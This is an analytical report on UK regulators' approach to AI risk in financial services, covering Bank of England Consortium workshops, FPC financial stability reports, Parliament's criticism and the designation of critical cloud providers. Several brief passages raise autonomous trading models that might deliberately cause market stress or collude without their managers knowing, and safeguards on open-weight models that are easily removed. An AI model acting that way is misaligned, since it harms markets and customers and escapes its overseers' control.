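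Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI fault in a given month. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least five firms have one in the same month is about one in 40 million. If every fault comes from a shared model, so that all ten firms fail together, the chance is one in 100. Each firm's own risk is 1% in both cases, so a firm cannot detect the danger of simultaneous failure by testing only its own systems.

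Members of the workshop reached a similar conclusion in June. They distinguished fast contagion, which might follow a supplier's outage within minutes, from slow contagion, in which correlated errors build up and may be noticed only when someone compares firms. They suggested that supervisors should ask whether each firm can use AI systems safely and whether the wider system can observe, test and contain them. They advised against forecasting specific outcomes and preferred wargaming, in which participants simulate a crisis to find out what might fail. This is sensible advice, but only the regulators can collect comparable data from many competing firms, and the Consortium cannot require them to.

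Emergency controls may also spread a problem. In February some members pointed out that a kill switch, which shuts down a faulty system, could interrupt payments. For example, a bank might use an AI system to screen every payment for fraud before releasing it. If the bank switched the system off because it was behaving strangely, payments would queue because nothing could clear them. Customers and other banks would not receive money they were counting on, and some might be unable to make their own payments. To avoid this, the bank would need a fallback, such as a simpler screening system, before it used the switch.

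Some members questioned whether AI-driven markets posed different risks from the algorithmic trading that firms have used for years. Others replied that AI adds scale and is non-deterministic, so it can respond differently to the same input. Non-determinism makes a system harder to test, because a firm cannot assume that a trading agent will repeat what it did in a trial. But it doesn't obviously make contagion worse, since random differences between firms' systems could make them less likely to trade in the same direction. The case for a new risk is stronger where firms share models, or where agents act too quickly for staff to intervene.

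In June the members also considered contagion that starts with customers. If many people used similar AI agents to manage their savings, for instance, the agents might all move money out of one bank at once. One member thought agents that drove customers' behaviour in this way would need stronger controls, including a way to stop them.

### AI edge cases

The workshop on edge cases covered valuable new AI applications whose complexity creates unfamiliar risks. Members decided that they did not need a precise definition of an edge case and concentrated on cases that a firm's usual controls no longer fit. Edge cases may also become routine, so any list of them would soon go out of date.

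At the February workshop, members asked whether special controls for particular AI uses would conflict with the regulators' preference for technology-neutral rules. Some answered that duties such as consumer protection apply whatever technology a firm uses. Members thought firms could still need specific measures for the riskiest systems, such as circuit breakers that halt activity at a preset point. These measures are compatible with technology-neutral rules, which can require a firm to control its risks and leave it to choose the controls.

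The workshop then tested six themes and found that systems failed in similar ways across them. By June it had turned this into a four-step method for when an AI system's outputs no longer match expectations:

1. Identify what type of failure has occurred.
2. Detect how it shows up in practice, using signals that the firm can observe.
3. Identify the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it.
4. Contain it with controls that the firm has defined in advance.

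Suppose a bank's AI agent approves small refunds after looking up the bank's refund policy. The bank changes the policy, but the agent keeps retrieving the old version. The failure is in retrieval, and the model may be working properly. Staff would see a rise in refunds that the new policy forbids. To diagnose the fault, they need a log of which document the agent retrieved for each decision. The bank might plan to control such a failure by stopping the agent from approving refunds and sending requests to staff.

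In a real incident, the bank would probably notice the extra refunds before it knew what type of failure had caused them. The method is therefore most useful beforehand, when the bank can work through likely failures and make sure it keeps the right logs. The example also shows why workshop participants wanted firms to manage the whole system, including prompts and retrieved documents, and not just the underlying model. Participants also suggested that firms voluntarily report outputs to give an industry-wide view, though firms may be reluctant to share evidence of their own failures.

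### Explainability and generative AI

The explainability workshop began with the problem that people used "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably, which made it harder to manage risk consistently. Some members thought definitions were receiving too much attention and wanted the industry to build models that were easier to explain. Participants settled on a definition based on outcomes, namely whether people can understand how a system makes decisions and whether it is behaving as intended.

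Members also distinguished global explainability, which covers a system's overall behaviour, from local explainability, which covers a single decision. A validator mostly needs global explanations, while a rejected loan applicant needs a local one. One member said in February that large language models can offer traceability because people can follow their reasoning. This is useful but can mislead, since the reasoning a model writes out does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

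By June the workshop's members had a more specific complaint about SS1/23, the PRA's statement on model risk. They reported that banks often class generative AI systems as high risk under this and similar frameworks, which can make the controls disproportionate. This is probably because generative AI is hard to explain and works with unstructured data, so banks are likely to rate it as complex even when its task is minor. A tool that summarises internal documents could then face some of the same checks as a model that decides who gets a mortgage.

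Workshop participants proposed that banks take account of mitigating factors, provided that they had strong governance and clear limits on what a system could do. Another member questioned whether complexity alone should determine the rating, since firms already had experience of complex models, and thought the harder problem with generative AI was its unpredictability. SS1/23 already takes a model's importance into account, so part of the problem may be that banks are applying it cautiously. In that case, the PRA could help by giving examples without changing the principles. Many members work for firms that would save money from lighter controls, so the PRA has reason to check the claim against what it sees in banks.

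Workshop participants also wanted firms to test each component as well as the whole system, because a supplier can update one model without changing the rest of the system. Members suggested separate guidance for companies that develop AI and those that deploy it, and scorecards to help firms apply the guidance consistently.

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

The explainability workshop's case study on quality assurance used human review as one of its safeguards. Elsewhere in the Consortium, members questioned how long firms could rely on it. In February some said that human review would come under strain as firms adopted agents and moved AI from back offices to markets. One expected errors to become so numerous and varied that people would struggle to detect them, and thought firms might need to monitor a system's individual components in real time. By June members described human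 review as widely used but impractical in some settings.

They suggested more wargaming and testing with unexpected data as an alternative. Testing cannot fully replace review, because it takes place before or apart from the live decision and will miss some failures. In June, the co-chairs raised a more direct substitute, an "execution boundary" that separates a language model's reasoning from the actions a system takes. For example, a model could propose a payment, and ordinary software with fixed rules would check the amount and recipient before sending it. Members said the techniques for building such guardrails were increasingly well established. Such a boundary can block a payment over a limit, but not an unwise payment that the rules permit, so people would still need to review some decisions.

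### The final publication and second phase

At the June meeting the co-chairs said that a final publication later in 2026 would bring together the workshops' outputs, which was more than members had expected from the terms of reference. Breeden and Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, had written to ministers in April. TLT's *The Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI* (2026), a law firm's note on that letter, had already advised clients to watch for the Consortium's report as a possible guide to regulators' thinking. The minutes, however, carry a disclaimer that the Consortium's outputs do not indicate future policy.

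The co-chairs also said that members' feedback would inform a second phase, but did not say what it would cover or when it would start. As of 6 December 2026, there was no sign that the regulators had released the final publication, issued minutes of any later meeting or begun the second phase.

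## Financial stability analysis, Parliament's criticism and the regulators' reply, 2025–2026

In April 2025, weeks before the Consortium's first meeting, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) published an account of how AI could threaten the financial system as a whole. In January 2026 a committee of MPs criticised the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. All three rejected the criticism in April 2026, but later that year they did some of what the MPs had asked.

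### Four ways AI could threaten the financial system

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the FPC explained why good supervision of each firm may not be enough. Supervisors can check that a bank's own models and controls are sound, but firms often lack the information or incentive to consider how their actions combine with those of others. A shock can therefore spread even when each firm has managed its own risks well. The FPC identified four areas where AI could contribute to this risk.

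One is firms' core decisions, such as whom to lend to and what to charge for insurance. If one bank loses money because its credit model is faulty, its supervisor can deal with that. But if many banks build their models on the same open-source component or data library, an unnoticed error could lead them all to underprice the same loans. Several large banks would then lose money together and cut back their lending, which would hurt borrowers who had no part in the mistake. The FPC compared this to the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders collectively mispriced risk. In 2025 the danger was mostly in the future for banks, whose use of AI in managing credit risk was still at an early stage, but insurers already used AI widely in pricing and underwriting.

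AI could also lead traders who rely on similar models and data to hold similar positions and try to sell at the same time. Borrowing makes this worse. A fund with £10 million of its own money might borrow £90 million to buy £100 million of bonds. A 2% fall in the price costs it £2 million and leaves it with £8 million of its own. If its holdings can be no more than ten times its own money, it must sell £18 million of bonds to reduce them from £98 million to £80 million. One fund could probably do this without much effect on the price. If AI models had led dozens of funds to buy the same bonds, their sales would push the price down further and force another round of selling.

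The FPC also raised the more speculative possibility that autonomous trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to cause it, or even collude without their managers knowing. Firms were experimenting with autonomous strategies in 2025, but these did not appear to be widely used, partly because many markets have too little good data to train them. AI might also make markets safer. Better risk management could mean that fewer funds are forced to sell, and investment managers could offer clients more varied portfolios.

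The third area is reliance on AI suppliers. An outage at one provider could stop many firms from delivering services such as urgent payments, especially if they could not switch quickly to another. The FPC cited the flawed software update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted banking and payments in July 2024. Firms that build their own models may still depend on outside companies for computing and data. Open-source models reduce dependence on any one seller, but a flaw in a popular one can affect all its users.

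The FPC's last concern was cyberattacks. AI could help criminals write convincing fraudulent messages, find weaknesses in software or corrupt the data that firms use to train models. If several large banks used models with the same security flaw, attackers could exploit it at all of them, and customers might lose confidence even in banks that were unaffected. Defenders can use AI too, so the FPC considered the overall effect uncertain.

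### The Consortium's place in the monitoring

The FPC proposed no new rules. It planned to monitor AI through the regulators' survey, the Consortium, conversations with market participants, supervisors' contact with firms, and regulatory and commercial data. The Bank would use the Consortium to learn how firms were using AI, get feedback on the monitoring plan, and identify and share good practice.

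This was a fairly modest role. The Consortium does not appear in the table the FPC published matching sources of information to each of the four risks. The omission is reasonable, because two dozen experts speaking under the Chatham House Rule can warn of a problem but cannot measure how common it is. The table includes reports of AI incidents as a possible future source, an idea Consortium members raised in June 2026.

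The Consortium's workshops on concentration and contagion largely overlap with the FPC's concerns about suppliers and markets. None of its workshops is mainly about cyberattacks, which became the FPC's most urgent AI concern in 2026.

### The July 2026 report

In April 2026 the FPC still saw no evidence that firms were using advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, though it expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. But in the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it concluded that rapid progress in frontier AI (the most capable models) had significantly increased the risk from cyber and operational weaknesses.

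The FPC relied partly on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The newest models had completed both of the institute's harder simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had done. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that AI could reliably break into a well-protected bank. The FPC still advised firms not to assume the remaining limits would last.

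Even when defenders use AI to find software flaws, the volume of fixes can strain banks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. A bank that uses thousands of pieces of software must check each flaw, find the systems it affects, and install and test a fix. A rushed fix may itself cause an outage, while a delay may let attackers exploit the flaw first.

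Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, make this race harder for defenders. The FPC cited evidence that they might lag the best closed models by only four to eight months, and that users can often remove their safeguards easily. Limiting access to the most capable closed models may therefore give banks only months of extra time to prepare.

The FPC set out three scenarios to illustrate what might happen next.

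| Scenario | What happens | Main danger to the financial system |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Defenders use AI well enough to keep ahead of attackers | Constant patching, outages from faulty fixes and reliance on a few AI providers |
| Alternative | Large firms adapt, but smaller suppliers and other sectors do so unevenly | A failure at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, disrupts many firms |
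| Worst case | AI improves quickly, attackers get access and firms adapt too slowly | Attacks on several firms at once disrupt payments, trading and settlement |

Shared suppliers matter in all three cases. Even in the best case, firms might come to depend on a handful of AI companies to find and fix their security flaws.

The FPC also looked at AI agents in payments and trading. Payment systems need certain and predictable results, but an AI agent may respond differently to the same request. If an agent pays the wrong company, it may be unclear who authorised the payment, who bears the loss, and where the cash will come from until the dispute is settled. Trading firms were using more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work. The FPC thought this could change if agents outperformed older models in tests, and asked whether regulators could see and contain agents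 that all acted alike. Bank staff were studying both subjects in depth.

### The November 2026 report

In the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC found that agents and open-weight models had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of interacting ones. In April 2025 it had described agents as "not widespread". The regulators' 2026 survey had since found them at most of the firms that answered in full, though usually with narrow powers.

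Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the FPC's concern that many agents at different institutions might respond to similar information, or to each other, which could make prices more volatile and leave firms short of cash. The committee also thought that shared technologies and providers were connecting firms more closely, so a fault could spread further.

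Both reports also covered a risk from the financing of the AI industry. AI companies were borrowing heavily, and by November the FPC thought the financing had become increasingly complex, circular and opaque. A fall in the value of these companies could hurt a bank that had lent to them, even if the bank used no AI.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The House of Commons Treasury Committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA. It began an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025 and published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. The committee mainly criticised the three authorities for taking a risky "wait and see" approach.

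The MPs made three main demands:

- **Stress tests.** The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests specific to AI, to prepare firms for market shocks that AI causes.
- **Guidance.** By the end of 2026, the FCA should publish practical guidance on how consumer protection rules and senior managers' responsibilities apply to AI.
- **Critical suppliers.** By the end of 2026, the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would bring them under the regulators' oversight.

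The Committee's evidence was strongest on suppliers. Parliament created the power to designate critical third parties in 2023, after the FPC recommended further measures in 2021, and the regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024. More than a year later the Treasury had not designated any company, and the Committee said it was unclear why. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, gave the demand for stress tests some support from inside the Bank when he discussed their potential value in evidence to the inquiry.

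"Wait and see" is a less fair description of the PRA's work. SS1/23 had included factors relevant to AI since 2023, although it did not cover insurers or many smaller lenders. The 2022 discussion paper covered the whole industry but had led to no proposals.

### The case for relying on existing rules

The Treasury Committee published the three replies on 16 April in *AI in financial services* (2026). All three authorities rejected the charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach and stressed that existing rules already applied to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026).

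Sarah Breeden, who co-chairs the Consortium, made the fullest argument in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She described the Bank's approach as "technology-agnostic", in line with the regulators' stated preference in 2022 for technology-neutral rules. This is practical when AI changes quickly, because the Bank does not have to rewrite its rules for each new kind of model. Breeden added that many respondents to the 2022 discussion paper had seen no regulatory barriers to safe adoption, and that industry had welcomed the PRA's approach.

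These two points do not really answer the MPs. A lack of barriers shows that the rules do not prevent firms from using AI, but the Committee wanted to know whether the rules protect customers and the financial system. Firms' approval is weak evidence of that, because firms would bear the cost of stricter rules.

Breeden's letter is more persuasive on how much work was under way. The PRA had made AI a supervisory priority for 2026 and planned to build on SS1/23 that year. In October 2025 it met chief risk officers from some of the largest firms to discuss how SS1/23 applies to AI, including how to sort models into tiers and validate them. The Bank had also held three roundtables with banks and insurers, where participants said risk management would need to change as firms adopted more complex AI.

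In the letter, Breeden cited the Consortium as further evidence that the Bank was active. She listed its four workshops, mentioned its discussions of agentic AI and said that it would publish a report in 2026. She did not name any policy that the Consortium had changed, which is not surprising because the group had met three times and its workshops were unfinished.

Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the other two replies. The Treasury expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties that year. The FCA pointed to its 2024 explanation of how the Consumer Duty and the rules for senior managers apply to AI, and to a scheme that gives firms data and computing power for experiments. It also expected to learn from the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance led by Sheldon Mills, a former co-chair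 of the Forum.

The disagreement was partly about whether monitoring counts as action. The Bank said it would "not hesitate to act when justified", but did not say what evidence would justify action. The MPs' case is stronger on system-wide risks than on risks to single firms, since the existing rules mostly require each firm to manage its own models and suppliers. The Mills Review later identified shared dependence on AI as a risk outside the framework for supervising individual firms, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

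### Stress tests: partly met

The Bank agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were useful for understanding AI, and described three pieces of work.

The Bank was analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, so that its wider stress tests would cover a broad range of outcomes. It was also adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. UK Finance reports that these may include CBEST and STAR-FS, in which security specialists imitate real attacks on a firm's systems, and that the Bank was putting more emphasis on disruption at many firms at once.

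The third piece of work was about AI agents trading in markets. In Project Logos, the Bank is working with the London centre of the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks. The project puts agents built on large language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market to observe how they behave. Researchers could, for instance, give every agent the same bad news and see whether they all sell. The Bank also suggested studying whether changing the agents' goals could reduce herding.

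None of this work is quite the test the MPs requested, and the Bank's reply did not commit to an AI-specific market stress test. Project Logos could show when agents tend to herd, but not whether a particular bank would survive the resulting fall in prices. The cyber tests examine real firms, but for a different kind of shock. There is a reasonable case for doing the research first, because a stress test needs a plausible scenario and nobody yet has much experience of markets full of AI agents.

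### FCA guidance: met in the form of examples

A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the review made seven recommendations but left the Consumer Duty and the regime for senior managers unchanged. The FCA would instead publish examples of good and poor practice and, within three to six months, review which activities it regulates.

The FCA published the examples as *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October 2026, ten weeks before the Committee's deadline. It drew them from its supervision, its discussions with industry and its schemes for testing AI.

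This is close to what the Forum's members asked for in 2022, which was case studies rather than prescriptive rules. It may not give the MPs everything they wanted. Examples can help a senior manager see what "reasonable steps" might look like, but they cannot establish what the manager must do in situations they do not cover.

### Critical third parties: largely met

On 10 July 2026 the Treasury designated its first four critical third parties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* that oversight began on 13 July. Each designation applies to one company within a larger group. According to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*, the four are Microsoft's Irish operating company, Oracle's UK subsidiary, and the companies that run Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses in Europe, the Middle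 East and Africa.

The Bank, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee these companies to reduce the chance that a failure at one company spreads through the financial system. The Express Tribune's *UK to regulate cloud service providers Microsoft, Google and others* (2026) lists cyberattacks and technology outages as the main risks. Banks and insurers must still check their own suppliers and plan for failures.

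In November, the Treasury designated five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, as critical third parties, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. That made nine in total.

The Treasury therefore met the deadline for the largest cloud providers, but it only partly met the Committee's request to include the major AI providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as computing, yet many banks use their clouds to run models from other developers. Designating a cloud company does not by itself bring those developers under oversight.

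In December 2025, a month before the Committee's criticism, the Bank reported that preparations for the designations were advancing and that Treasury officials were gathering evidence. The process was therefore already under way, though the MPs may have sped it up.

### Designated companies with staff on the Consortium

Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Bloomberg all had employees on the Consortium in June 2026. The Bank and the FCA now oversee these companies as critical third parties. They also chair the Consortium, where these companies' employees discuss AI risks, including dependence on suppliers.

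Under the Consortium's rules, members must declare such conflicts, and the co-chairs decide how to respond. The rules do not automatically exclude an employee of a designated company from a discussion of critical suppliers.

There are good reasons to include these companies. Their engineers know more than most bank staff about how cloud and AI services fail, and the Consortium has no say over which companies become critical third parties or what the regulators require of them. But because the minutes do not name speakers, supplier-friendly views could influence the Consortium's advice unnoticed. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no published criticism of the companies' membership.

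### Other forums and plans

The Consortium is one of several groups working on AI in UK finance, and some of the others have produced more practical material. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group's AI Taskforce, set up in 2024, has published a review of existing guidance, a model for dividing security responsibilities between AI providers and financial firms, and two cyberattack scenarios that firms can use in exercises. In June 2026 the wider group issued guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience.

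The Bank's Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum has a narrower membership than the Consortium and deals only with cyber defence. The government's Financial Services AI Adoption Plan is mainly about helping firms use AI. techUK, which has a member on the Consortium, has proposed that the Consortium take on the governance of agentic AI. This work would suit its mix of banks, technology companies and academics, but under its present terms the Consortium could only recommend controls for agents. The regulators would have to decide whether to require them.
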